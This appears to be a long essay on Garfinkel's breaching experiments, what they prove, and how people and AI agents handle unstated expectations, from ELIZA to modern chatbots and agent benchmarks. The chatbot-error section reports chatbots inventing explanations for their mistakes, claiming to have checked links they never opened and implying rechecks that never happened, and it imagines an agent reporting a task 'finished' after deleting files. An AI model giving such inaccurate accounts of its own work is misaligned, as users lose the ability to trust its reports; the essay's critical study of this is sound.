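Garfinkel published nothing on early chatbots, but Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI in situated action* that archival materials make it possible to reconstruct his interest in them. In a 1966 grant proposal, he explained that such programs were useful to him because the researcher knows the rules that produce the machine's replies and the user doesn't. If the user finds more sense in a reply than the rules put there, the researcher can study how the user found it. Garfinkel also proposed varying what users believed about their partner, for instance by telling some that it was human.

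Garfinkel spent 1967 and 1968 at Harvard, where he worked on ELIZA with some of Weizenbaum's collaborators. In a recorded discussion in March 1968, he compared a conversation with the program to a violin duet in which ELIZA played one part, and nobody could tell what it was doing until the other violinist joined in. Weizenbaum had explained how the program transformed a line of text. Garfinkel thought this explanation was correct but left out what the user did to turn the line into an answer.

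Garfinkel continued at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1969 with LYRIC, a program that Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed for teaching. He and a student, William Korn, rewrote a script for it that resembled DOCTOR. One of their versions, GABBER, answered "Your what?" when the user typed "my", even if the user had just mentioned problems with his mother. In two others, PERM01 and PERM02, they randomised the replies so that nobody could predict them from GABBER's rules. They also typed in, as a user's remarks, the evasive phrases that programs like ELIZA used as replies.

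Garfinkel wanted the program to break down. In one run, he typed only hesitations, such as "Uh" and a promise that he was thinking about what to say, until the terminal printed "MACHINE DOWN". A human listener would probably have waited, or told him to take his time. People recognise "uh" as a sign that the speaker means to go on, and they wait to speak. The script could not do this, and its failure drew attention to something listeners do without noticing. In another run, Korn answered the program's questions with the words of a Beatles song. The program eventually printed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor.

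These were breaching experiments performed on a machine. They are limited as evidence about users because Garfinkel and Korn, who knew how the scripts worked, did the typing. The runs show where the program could no longer keep up its side of the conversation, but not how someone who took it seriously would have coped. Fifteen runs survive in the archive, and the research seems to have ended when a grant application failed.

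Garfinkel's explanation of why ELIZA's users felt understood therefore depends heavily on the counselling experiment. He thought they read each reply as a response to what they had just typed, as people do with anyone, and relied on the program to follow the same basic expectations until something went wrong. Because ELIZA did so little to make sense of the conversation, its users did more, and Garfinkel believed this extra work left them more satisfied with it. This last step is the least secure, because his 1959 list of findings includes no measure of satisfaction, and the physics student said that part of the advice he received left him somewhat unhappy.

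Weizenbaum and Garfinkel were partly answering different questions. Weizenbaum was concerned with what users came to believe about the program, and Garfinkel with how they made sense of its replies. A member of the office staff could have interpreted every line by ordinary methods and still falsely believed that ELIZA cared about her. Garfinkel's account explains how she would reach that belief without supposing that anything was wrong with her mind. He regarded the meaning people found in such exchanges as real, because they had produced it in the same way as any other meaning. That is a sensible position for a sociologist studying conversation, but to a student deciding whether to leave university, it matters more whether the adviser knew anything about him.

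There is also evidence that many users were not deluded. The sociologist Sherry Turkle interviewed ELIZA users and found that, with experience, they could phrase their remarks to help the program give sensible replies or to provoke nonsense. Wardrip-Fruin observes that doing either required some understanding of how the program worked. The users who helped it were making sense of both sides of the conversation, and at least some of them must have known they were doing so.

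### How much a reply reveals

If one side can do all the interpreting, a smooth conversation is weak evidence that both sides share a background. The physics student asked twelve questions and could use every answer, even though the person answering would have said the same things whatever he asked.

Conversation analysts have good reason to treat a reply as a sign of how the listener understood the last remark. The wife's question about the record store showed her husband she had worked out that he must have stopped somewhere with Dana, because she would probably have asked something else if she had misunderstood him. The counsellor's "yes" would have been the same whether or not the counsellor had understood the question. Suchman's photocopier users had the same difficulty when they took the next instruction on the display as confirmation that they had done the last step correctly.

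A conversation can also run smoothly because one side has given up on being understood. Stommel and colleagues, whose research Erdal summarises, recorded a robot called Pepper giving a health survey to 36 older people. They found more than 300 misunderstandings, with at least one in every interview. One participant tried to answer "ten" on a scale from nought to ten. The robot didn't react at first and then registered "naught". When it repeated the question, the participant said "nine", and the survey moved on with an answer that the robot could process but the participant knew was wrong.

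Modern language models are very different from ELIZA or a table of random numbers. A current model that receives the physics student's question will write about physics degrees, and its reply will change if he mentions the Air Force. Like the wife, it can ask a question that makes sense only in light of what has already been said. Someone talking to such a model is not doing all the interpretive work, so Garfinkel's explanation of ELIZA doesn't apply unchanged.

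A reply is evidence of what a system has taken into account only if a different understanding would have produced a different reply. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to tidy her files, and it reports that it has finished. She assumes that any sensible helper would keep her old tax returns, so she takes "finished" to mean that they are safe. But the agent could have given the same report after deleting them. Excellent earlier replies may make her less likely to check. This argument is an inference from Garfinkel's experiment, and how often current agents miss such requirements would have to be measured separately.

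### Whispering around a voice agent

Recordings show that people still do a good deal of work on behalf of newer systems. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) drew on 100 encounters between museum visitors and a Pepper robot in France in 2022, and on 11 recordings from 2025 of people using ChatGPT's voice mode. They analysed three episodes in detail. The robot followed fixed rules and ChatGPT used a language model, but both appeared to rely on silence to detect when a person had finished speaking. Either might therefore respond to anything it picked up, including remarks people meant for one another.

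In the museum, two visitors lowered their voices whenever they spoke to each other and raised them again for the robot. One of them said goodbye to it three times, and after the third goodbye the robot said hello.

Three men at a card table handled the problem more quietly. One of them, a beginner, asked ChatGPT how many cards each player should get. His friend Guillaume held up three fingers and mouthed the number. ChatGPT answered that players generally start with ten, though they could adjust this. When the beginner said his friend preferred three, ChatGPT replied that three was perfect to start with. Another player smiled and laughed under his breath.

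ChatGPT's reply fitted the beginner's remark, and the conversation continued smoothly. But the reply gave the players no reason to think the system could identify the right number for their game, since it had just recommended a different one. They seem to have noticed this, because they exchanged doubts in whispers and gestures that the phone wouldn't pick up.

The third episode involved Emma, a woman with impaired sight who had never used a voice agent. She wanted ChatGPT to read her a newspaper article. When it announced what it was about to do, she said "yes" or "alright", as people do to show they are following. Each time, it started its next sentence, broke off and began again. After the fifth time, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue. She didn't respond this way again in the remaining minutes, and the interruptions stopped.

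Emma had to give up a signal that people normally use to show a speaker they are following. Rudaz and colleagues conclude that the work of keeping such conversations going still falls overwhelmingly on the human. Three episodes are too few to establish how widespread this is, and one of the researchers was a player in the card game. The system also interrupted her because of how it timed its turns, so the interruptions are little evidence of how well it understood her words. Developers have already built systems that predict when a speaker will finish instead of waiting for silence, and these might let her say "yes" without being interrupted.

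### Asking a chatbot why

Garfinkel learned most from conversations that went wrong, but researchers in his tradition have seldom studied what happens when a chatbot makes a mistake. Mlynář and colleagues reviewed 53 publications on how people interact with AI. By Erdal's count, only two of these were about chatbots, and neither involved a language model.

Erdal therefore searched about a million conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to make available between April 2023 and April 2024, looking for cases where a user recognised a factual error and kept pursuing it over several turns. He searched for words such as "wrong" near the start of a user's message, and for repeated apologies from the chatbot. He found 24 conversations, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and analysed six closely.

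Users corrected the chatbot, tested it with questions whose answers they already knew, suggested reasons for the error and asked it to confirm them, or complained. One user asked about the asteroid Perdix and noticed that the chatbot gave the wrong catalogue number. When the user supplied the right one, the chatbot apologised and described the asteroid. The user asked why it had given the other number and whether it had hallucinated, the usual term for when a language model presents false information as fact. It replied that this was an error, not a hallucination. When the user pressed further, it suggested that it might have mixed up two pieces of information.

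The user treated the chatbot as accountable, much as the families treated the students who behaved like boarders. But Erdal argues that a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer, so its explanation is a plausible continuation of the conversation. He calls this "performative accountability". The chatbot's answers take the form of the explanation the user demanded, but they don't report what caused the error.

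An experiment by Pütz and Esposito, which Erdal also describes, shows that such an explanation may depend little on the facts. They asked a language model whether 9791 is a prime number, and it said no, which is wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised, said it had misspoken and gave the correct answer. When they asked whether it was sure now, it apologised again and returned to the wrong answer. Both times its wording suggested that it had rechecked the number. A newer model might well get the answer right and stick to it, but the exchange shows that a convincing account of rechecking isn't evidence that any took place.

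Not everyone wanted an explanation. One user asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case and got a false description. The user repeated the name of the case, received much the same description, and left. Twenty-nine seconds later, someone at the same internet address opened a new conversation with the same request. Erdal's search favoured users who stayed to argue, so his collection can't show how many people leave instead.

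Another user wanted the web page with drivers for a laptop, and the chatbot kept supplying links that didn't work. "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister," the user wrote. The chatbot apologised and said the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked any link. Many newer systems can open web pages, so the same statement from one of them might be true, but the user would need a record of which pages it had opened to tell.

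## What the breaching experiments prove and what they do not

Garfinkel grew stricter over the years about what people should call his demonstrations. In 1967 he wrote that they were not properly experimental. At a seminar in 1992, he told a visitor that he called them tutorial problems, or exercises when he was in a bad mood, and added, "I never call them experiments." But he had called them experiments for years, and in the 1963 paper on trust he labelled the two parties E and S, for experimenter and subject, and tabulated the tick-tack-toe players' reactions.

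Ruth Ayaß, in a chapter of Bergmann and Meyer's *Ethnomethodologie reloaded* (2021), thinks this presentation encouraged people to misread the demonstrations as a research method. In her view, they intervene in an everyday situation and show the consequences, but they don't test a hypothesis, isolate a variable or produce findings about families or games as such.

A demonstration can still be good evidence. Anyone can find the blind spot in one eye by closing the other and moving a dot across a page until it vanishes. This needs no control group, because readers can repeat it on themselves and one success shows that the blind spot exists. The demonstration doesn't show what causes the blind spot or how large it is in most people. Readers who wince when the student asks what a flat tire is have checked part of Garfinkel's claim in the same way, though probably only those who share the woman's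 expectations will wince.

If the demonstrations test nothing, as Ayaß says in their defence, critics can't complain about missing controls, but Garfinkel's followers can't cite them as evidence of how people behave either. Garfinkel did make predictions, though, and he conceded that the one about embarrassment had come out neither right nor wrong. So it is fair to ask how well the demonstrations support the claims people usually draw from them: that there are expectations nobody states, that there are a great many, that people share them, and that people enforce them as a moral matter. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

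### Whether they exist, and how many there are

A single clear case is enough to show that unstated expectations exist, so it doesn't matter here that Garfinkel chose which excerpts to print. The woman in the car pool had never told her listener not to ask what she meant, and she objected when he asked.

The sociologist James Coleman saw little value in such results. In his 1968 review of Garfinkel's book for the *American Sociological Review*, he complained that the approach had produced no real insight. He thought readers who got through the difficult prose would find only commonplaces.

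Some of the results seem obvious only in hindsight. The sociologist John Heritage, whom Ayaß quotes, observed that conversations broke down so quickly and completely that even Garfinkel was surprised. The students who haggled also turned out to be wrong about something every customer supposedly knows. Still, Coleman has a point. The finding that friends dislike being cross-examined is minor, and it matters only if the larger claims hold up.

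The breaches are weak evidence that there are many such expectations. Garfinkel published about a dozen kinds of breach, and each disturbed only one or a few expectations. He had better evidence from the parking meter conversation, which his students could never finish explaining.

The number of expectations also depends on how one counts them. One student asked what a flat tire was, and another asked in what respect his friend wanted to know how he was. They may have broken two expectations, or a single general one, that listeners let ordinary vagueness pass. Garfinkel's headings in the 1963 paper suggest the lower count. He classed the clarification exercise as a breach of the "congruency of relevances", Schutz's term for the assumption that differences between two people's life histories don't matter for the purpose at hand. He classed another exercise under the assumption that two people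 would see the same things if they changed places. Counted this way, the background might contain only a handful of assumptions, few enough to fit on a card.

But a newcomer with the card would know only not to question whatever any competent person would understand, without knowing what that was. To make the card usable, somebody would have to add entries for flat tires, greetings and old movies, which would make the list long again. No experiment can settle how many expectations there are, because the number depends on how finely somebody describes them.

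### Anger without a control group

The claim about moral enforcement rests on the anger the students reported, and relying on the students is an obvious weakness. They knew what each assignment was meant to produce and wrote their reports for the teacher who had set it. Most of the people they provoked were friends and relatives, who were reacting to a particular son or fiancée as well as to a breach.

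The students' reports are more credible because they include many results that the assignments were not meant to produce. Two families took the boarder act for a joke, sales clerks calmly considered low offers, and several students enjoyed being suspicious of their friends. Students who only wanted to please their teacher would have reported more of the expected reactions. Garfinkel had tape recordings of the medical-school interview, and Ayaß points out that his transcripts preserve the stammering and nervous laughter. "My orientation is all off," one student said. The recordings make it much harder to doubt that these students were upset, though they don't establish what upset them.

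To show that the breach itself caused the anger, Garfinkel needed a comparison group, but he reported none. A second group of students could have interrupted their friends just as abruptly, but with sensible questions, such as where the woman had got her tire mended. If those friends had been equally annoyed, the interruption alone would explain the anger.

A defender of Garfinkel can agree with critics that the students were rude without giving up his explanation, since the question about the tire is rude only because it breaks an expectation. The boarders spoke politely, and their families still called them rude. Public-spirited behaviour can also cause offence. When the sociologist Earl Babbie had students pick up litter and mend street signs that were not their responsibility, passers-by reacted badly.

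The defence works less well against the suspicion of mockery. On Garfinkel's account, a woman should be upset because she can't make sense of the student's question, but if she thinks he is making fun of her, she has an explanation, even if it is the wrong one. The tick-tack-toe study allows a rough comparison of the two ideas. Players who had stopped seeing the game as tick-tack-toe and found nothing to replace it seem to have understood less of what was going on than those who thought the student was cheating, yet they stayed calmer.

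Garfinkel thought the accusers were more upset because they clung to the original rules. It is at least as plausible that they were angry because they thought somebody had wronged them. Babbie's passers-by fit this reading too. They had assumed that the student made the mess or was being forced to clean it up, and they often joined in once they learned the truth. Under either explanation, people objected to a departure from what they expected, so the claim about enforcement still holds. It is less certain that they objected because the situation had stopped making sense.

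Lewis Coser attacked both ethnomethodology as a whole and the fashion for statistical technique in his 1975 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, *Two Methods in Search of a Substance*. He compared ethnomethodologists to a sect with a private language and called their work "an orgy of subjectivism" that ignored how wealth and power shape people's lives. Most of this criticism concerns what they chose not to study, and a study that leaves out social class can still be right about families.

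But Coser's complaint does expose a gap in the evidence. The people who lost their tempers in the clarification exercise were the students' friends, acquaintances and partners. A junior clerk whose manager asked her exactly what she meant by "late" would probably answer politely, even if she found the question silly. If so, the right to be understood without explaining oneself depends partly on being able to insist on it. Garfinkel had almost no evidence on this, because few of his students tried an exercise on anyone who depended on them.

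### Asking for a seat on the subway

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist best known for his experiments on obedience, ran a breaching experiment with some of the comparisons that Garfinkel's lacked. In the 1970s he sent his students into crowded New York subway trains to ask able-bodied passengers for their seats. Subway seats go to whoever gets there first. Milgram called this a residual rule, one that people largely agree on but don't notice until somebody violates it. He and John Sabini, one of the students, published the results in 1978 as *On Maintaining Social Norms*.

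In the plainest version, the student asked, "Excuse me. May I please have your seat?" and gave no reason. In another, the student added a poor reason, that it was hard to read a book standing up. To see what would happen if passengers had time to prepare, Milgram had two students board by different doors and act like strangers. Within the passenger's hearing, one asked the other whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat.

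| How the student asked | Gave up the seat | Slid over to make room | Kept the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Wanted to read a book | 37% | 5% | 58% |
| Passenger had overheard the plan | 27% | 10% | 63% |

Milgram and Sabini explained the first row by saying that passengers supplied a reason themselves. Passengers might think that a stranger who makes such a request must be ill, in which case it isn't a violation. They could no longer assume this when the stranger gave reading a book as the reason. Garfinkel's counselling students had similarly found sense in random answers, but the subway study has a comparison to support the idea. Each version involved only about forty passengers, but the fall from 68 per cent who stood up or moved over to 42 per cent is unlikely to be chance.

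The last row is harder to interpret. Passengers who overheard the plan were given no reason either, so they too could have imagined an illness, yet most of them refused. Perhaps the passengers who had no warning complied because the request startled them and they couldn't think of a reply in time. But someone who asks a stranger for an opinion before requesting a seat doesn't sound very ill, so overhearing the plan may also have made illness a less believable explanation.

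A large majority of passengers who heard the plain request made room, which doesn't look much like enforcement. The students suffered more than the passengers. They felt anxious and embarrassed, many could not get the words out, and some who were given a seat felt they had to look ill to deserve it. The Independent reports that the prospect of asking alone made one student sick. Milgram tried it himself and, according to Slate, felt "as if I were going to perish". In *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat*, a 2004 New York Times article, Maury Silver recalled that he was only auditing the class and so refused to take part, though he and Sabini later assigned the exercise to their own students.

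Milgram took this distress as a sign of what normally stops people from breaking such rules. On that view, people mostly restrain themselves, and bystanders seldom have to do anything. The students who dreaded haggling fit this well. But asking a stranger for any favour risks a refusal, as Slate notes, and some of the distress may have come from that. Having another group of students ask passengers for the time would have helped to separate the distress of breaking a rule from the distress of risking a refusal.

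When two New York Times reporters repeated the request in 2004, 13 of 15 people gave up their seats, according to The Independent. The sample was too small and the approach too informal to show that New Yorkers had become more obliging.

Milgram and colleagues measured enforcement by bystanders more directly in 1986, by pushing into 129 queues around New York. An intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said, "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," and faced forward. Somebody objected 54 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of the time when there were two intruders. When two of Milgram's assistants stood in the queue as buffers and did nothing, objections to a single intruder fell to 5 per cent. The people in these queues presumably disapproved of pushing in whether or not the assistants were there, so silence is poor evidence that nobody minds. *Norm enforcement in the city*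 (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) found extensive laboratory evidence that people will bear a cost to punish someone for breaking a norm, but little evidence from ordinary settings.

Ayaß would object to using queue-jumping as evidence for Garfinkel's claims, because people recognise it and know how to respond. She suggests that a real breach would be to stand with one's back to the person in front, or to wait patiently and then walk away on reaching the counter. Nobody has a ready answer to that. By this standard the subway request falls in between, since a passenger can always say no but may have no idea why anyone would ask. The best-controlled studies are therefore about rule-breaking that people can recognise, while the evidence about actions that make no sense still comes mainly from Garfinkel.

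### Deceiving people and upsetting them

Alvin Gouldner made the harshest ethical criticism of the experiments in *The Coming Crisis of Western Sociology* (1970). He wrote that the victim's cry of pain was Garfinkel's moment of triumph, and that in these studies "objectivity and sadism become delicately intertwined".

Ayaß replies that the students were exposed as well. They were disrupting a world they shared with the people they provoked, and those people shouted at them and doubted their good faith. This is true, and it helps explain why some students refused the assignments or found excuses. But it is a weak defence of Garfinkel, because he had set the task and the relatives had never agreed to take part. Ayaß also makes an argument that seems to support Gouldner. She argues that people can't easily undo such an experience, because someone who has once seen the familiar world break down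 is likely to remain a little wary of it.

In the same collection, Erhard Schüttpelz reports that Garfinkel's assistant told the students in the counselling study afterwards that the answers had been random, and recorded their reactions. The students were disappointed, and some stayed indignant, even if they thought they had learned something important or approved of the research in retrospect. Garfinkel discussed these reactions in his 1959 paper but left them out of the 1967 book.

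Sociology teachers still assign breaching exercises, usually milder than Garfinkel's. Matthew Braswell questioned the practice in *Teaching Sociology* in 2014, because it makes students perform the breach and uses unsuspecting people as objects. Ethical objections also make the most upsetting demonstrations the least likely to be repeated with proper controls. A researcher today would struggle to get permission to spend three hours convincing medical school applicants that their judgement of people was worthless.

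### How much common sense people have in common

Garfinkel's evidence that people share background knowledge comes mostly from his students in Los Angeles and the people they knew. Norms differ between cultures, so this group's reactions can't establish what people elsewhere take for granted. Even within the group, Garfinkel didn't measure whether the knowledge was shared. He inferred that it was because people behaved as though everyone knew what they knew.

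Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tried to measure common sense in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 claims of many kinds to find out whether people agreed with each claim and whether they knew that others agreed. On this approach, a person has a lot of common sense if she tends to side with the majority and to know what the majority thinks. A claim is commonsensical if people agree about it and know that they do.

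Whiting and Watts also use a collective measure, the fraction *q* of claims shared by a fraction *p* of people, where everyone in the group has to accept every claim in the set. For example, if the same six of ten people all accept the same five of twenty claims, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.25. They found that at most a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims, whereas both fractions could be close to one if nearly everybody shared nearly all of common sense.

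This is a demanding test because a population can be nearly unanimous about each claim and still contain very few people who accept the whole list. Suppose 95 per cent of people accept each of a hundred claims, and accepting one has no bearing on accepting another. Only about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰) would accept all hundred, and about 36 per cent would accept all of any given twenty. In reality, people who accept one claim are more likely to accept others, so the share would fall more slowly as the list grows.

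The result doesn't refute Garfinkel. He had denied that common understanding consists of agreement on a list of propositions, and a survey of propositions can't contradict that. If anything, the result supports him. People who differ over so many claims still buy groceries from each other and share lifts to work, so something other than a common list must be helping them to manage. The individual results weakly support him too. Age and gender made no difference to how much common sense a person had, but social perceptiveness did, and perceptiveness is more like a skill than a stock of beliefs. However, people score higher on the measure for knowing what others think, so it isn't surprising that perceptive people do well on it.

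The study raises another problem for Garfinkel. The friend protested that everyone understood his statements. If people share less than they suppose, some of this confidence is misplaced, and they may get angry at someone who "must know" but doesn't. Agreement in the study was strongest on plainly worded statements of fact about the everyday physical world. Garfinkel's expectancies were mostly about how to treat people, where agreement may well be weaker.

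Garfinkel's defenders also can't dismiss every survey by saying that background understanding is a shared method. They would need evidence that people share the method, and his demonstrations don't provide it for anyone outside the students' circle. Researchers could test this by giving pairs of strangers from different backgrounds an ordinary job to do together, such as moving a sofa, and recording where they run into trouble. A pair might do the job without difficulty even if they disagree about many of Whiting and Watts's claims.

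### In the head or in what people do

The word "expectancy" suggests a mental state. On this reading, the woman in the car pool had a tacit belief that her listener knew what a flat tire was. The student's question contradicted that belief, and her shock revealed that she had held it. Garfinkel's writing often invites this reading, as when he described what a player expects his opponent to expect of him.

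He also rejected it bluntly in the 1963 paper, where he wrote that there was no reason to look under the skull, since nothing of interest was to be found there but brains. According to Ayaß, Schutz had described the assumptions that make up a person's experience of daily life. Garfinkel instead treated these assumptions as something people have to bring about together in what they say and do, which is why another person can disrupt them. In a queue, for example, anyone can see where the line ends from the way people stand and face, without asking them what they believe.

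Someone who believes in tacit assumptions can reply that people stand like that because they know how queues work, and that this knowledge must be somewhere in their heads. Most ethnomethodologists need not deny this. They argue that a sociologist can describe the order in the queue without first describing what is in anyone's head, and that this order is what the people in the queue rely on.

Most of the breaches don't help us choose between these readings, because a mother's anger is consistent with both. The haggling exercise comes closer to separating them. A researcher who collected the customers' beliefs about marked prices would have learned what they assumed about shops, but those assumptions were wrong about what happens at some of the counters.

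The dispute matters in practice to anyone who wants to write the background down for a newcomer or a machine. If the background consists of tacit beliefs, the work is hard but straightforward. People need the right prompt, and a breach may be a good one. Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) use breaches this way in *Experiencing the Future Mundane*. They built a mock-up of near-future television, in which a film adapts to its viewers using their personal data and the smart devices around them, and invited the public to watch. The show deliberately exposed workings that such a system would normally hide. This called into question what everyone knows about watching television, and viewers began to talk about what they expected of it.

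Nobody had to deceive or humiliate the viewers. Crabtree and colleagues argue that a breach needn't cause trouble, as long as it unsettles common-sense knowledge. Direct questions can also reveal some of people's expectations. Crabtree and colleagues describe a study for the BBC in which the polling company Ipsos asked 150 people in workshops about possible uses of generative AI, and learned that they weren't ready for it to create and personalise programmes. So the value of a breach depends on whether it brings out expectations that people wouldn't have mentioned in a workshop.

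If the background is something people do, then what they say about it afterwards describes a practice, and may describe it poorly. The written list can still be useful, as a recipe is to someone who can cook. But it would help to check the list against recordings of people at work and to include plenty of examples, since a reader may learn from an example what no sentence on the list states.

On either reading, deriving a written rule from a breach is harder than it looks, because a breach shows that somebody minded but not which of several possible expectations was at stake. Milgram's method of changing one detail of the request at a time can rule some of them out, but each comparison takes dozens of passengers and tests only the explanations somebody has thought of.

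One of his former students, Dr Carraher, recalled in the New York Times article that she had asked an elderly woman for her seat. The woman snapped that if she had been standing and Carraher sitting, it would have been quite reasonable to ask for the seat. Her objection was based on her age, not on who got there first. If Carraher had written down only that the woman refused, a researcher would have counted her as one more person defending first come, first served.

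## What AI agents do with requirements nobody states

Anyone who wants an AI agent to respect a request's unstated requirements has to work out what they are. One way to start is to repeat the exercise Garfinkel gave his students, writing the request's words on the left of a page and what the person expected the listener to understand on the right.

### A request in two columns

The request here is an invented illustration. A woman tells an agent that can use her phone, "Send everyone the photos from Saturday." On Saturday she gave a party for her father's seventieth birthday. Her six words go in the left-hand column, and the right-hand column might begin like this:

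| Kind of item | What she expects the agent to understand |
|---|---|
| Referents | "Everyone" means the guests. "The photos" means the pictures of the party, and leaves out the one she took of her insurance card that morning. |
| Purpose | The guests should have something to remember the day by. |
| Limits on means | The agent shouldn't make the pictures public, delete the originals or pay for extra storage. |
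| Manner | Each guest gets one message, at a reasonable hour, with a short and friendly note. |
| What counts as finished | The guests can open the pictures, and she hears about anyone the agent couldn't reach. |

Referents are the people and things her words pick out. The agent could probably find most of the guests on the calendar invitation, though it might miss a neighbour who dropped in. The purpose helps the agent make choices that the other rows leave open. Guests don't need twelve nearly identical pictures of the cake, but they may want the only picture of an aunt who rarely visits, even if it is blurred.

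The rows overlap, since leaving out the insurance card could count as understanding what "the photos" means or as protecting the woman's privacy. The overlap does little harm, because the rows are only reminders for whoever fills them in. Someone who thinks hard about which guests she meant can easily forget to consider what counts as finishing the job.

### Would she demand an explanation?

The right-hand column could grow without end, as it did for Garfinkel's students, and some things people might write there aren't part of the request. The woman may like her pictures in the order she took them without requiring anyone to keep that order. Garfinkel's account of accountability suggests that an item belongs to the request if violating it would make the requester demand an explanation, though he never proposed this as a test.

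If the agent put the pictures on a public web page, the woman would want to know why. If it sorted them by file name, she might rearrange them, but she wouldn't ask for an explanation. By this test, privacy is part of her request and the order of the pictures is only a preference.

A user can't object to something she hasn't noticed, and she may not notice for months that the agent deleted the originals. The test therefore has to be whether she would object if she knew. That requires a prediction, and people get such predictions wrong. Garfinkel's students expected sales clerks to be angry at a low offer, but few were.

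The test can also miss items, however well we predict the woman's reactions, because somebody has to think of each violation before asking how she would react to it. Whoever filled in the table might not have thought of an agent that "improves" the pictures by smoothing the wrinkles from her father's face. She would certainly demand an explanation for that, so it belongs in the column. The column may therefore be incomplete even when nobody can think of another violation.

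Records of real requests can reveal requirements that nobody would have imagined. For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), annotators read sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They judged whether the user's first instruction covered every requirement that later proved necessary, and whether an agent could have inferred the missing ones. A user who has to add a requirement halfway through has shown that it mattered, but these records contain only the requirements that users noticed in time to mention.

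### Predicting what people find appropriate

An agent needs to know something about what people find acceptable and to use that knowledge when nobody has raised the matter. Researchers have to measure these two abilities separately. If the woman asked a language model whether her guests would mind having their pictures on a public page, her question would already point to privacy as the issue, but when she just asks it to send the photos, she gives no such hint.

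Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured only models' knowledge of norms in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, then compared each model's error with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

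OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, the only kind people could give, it still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 per cent.

The comparison favoured the models, because they were predicting an average while the people were giving their own opinions. Someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine may know that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are largely reporting a shared standard. A later study of the same scenarios, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, dealt with the problem by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. The six models it covered still clearly outperformed the average person.

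Some errors concerned what a phrase means to people who know the setting. The Americans rated reading in church at 6.4, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a distraction from the service. Every model they tested also rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds like a fault, though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

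The models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging several models' estimates helped little in the later study. Averaging several people's estimates helped a great deal because their errors differed. The models' shared errors suggest that a second model may be a poor check on whether the first has misjudged a norm. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

These results are evidence that a machine doesn't have to live among people to learn their everyday norms. The evidence covers only general norms, though, because each scenario describes a behaviour in a type of place and gives no history. The wife in the parking meter conversation, by contrast, needed to know about a particular boy and a particular pair of loafers.

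The results are also about one country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares model estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked to estimate the average rating in each society. The differences between societies in their estimates were less than half as large as those in the survey.

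The models were also poor at telling which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the survey's ratings across societies, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the pattern and 0 no relation. The average ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 across models. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ in the former.

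Asking in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. The survey samples were mostly students and weren't representative, though limiting the comparison to students made little difference for GPT-5, the only model the researchers checked this way.

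An agent that knows what people in a country expect on average may still be wrong about the person it works for. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people agreed with each other less about scenarios set in their own country than about scenarios set elsewhere. The average guest might be happy to appear in a shared album, but the woman's brother might have asked her for years to keep his children's faces off the internet.

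The person's circumstances may be unusual too. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) consists of 400 requests for help based on situations in human rights reports. A refugee without papers might ask how to treat a burn without mentioning that going to a hospital is dangerous for her, because this is part of her life. Her message may still contain a clue, such as an elaborate workaround for a problem that a doctor could easily solve. A model that assumes the usual circumstances will tell her to see a doctor.

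### Sharing a pair of earphones

Norms can affect what a request refers to as well as how to carry it out. A helper who is asked to clear the glasses from a dinner table should leave those that people are still drinking from. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether language models can use unstated norms to work out what a request refers to, in tasks such as cleaning and tidying. But the models only have to answer questions. To find out what agents do, researchers have to give them a request and something to act on.

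Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. They wrote 205 scenarios in four categories:

- In 70 scenarios, the agent had to infer an unstated goal. Someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through.
- In 56, a careless action could do severe and irreversible damage, for example by deleting old documents that had no backup.
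- In 46, the agent had to protect private information, such as internal comments on pricing in an email thread that the user wants to forward to a supplier.
- In 33, the agent had to adapt to a user's needs, for example by enlarging the text for someone with impaired sight.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone using a file that described the apps, their current settings, the available actions and their effects. The agent saw the request and the list of apps and actions, but it had to use an action to check any setting. When the agent declared the task complete or had taken 50 steps, GPT-5.2 compared what the agent had done with a list of criteria. The agent passed only if it met all of them.

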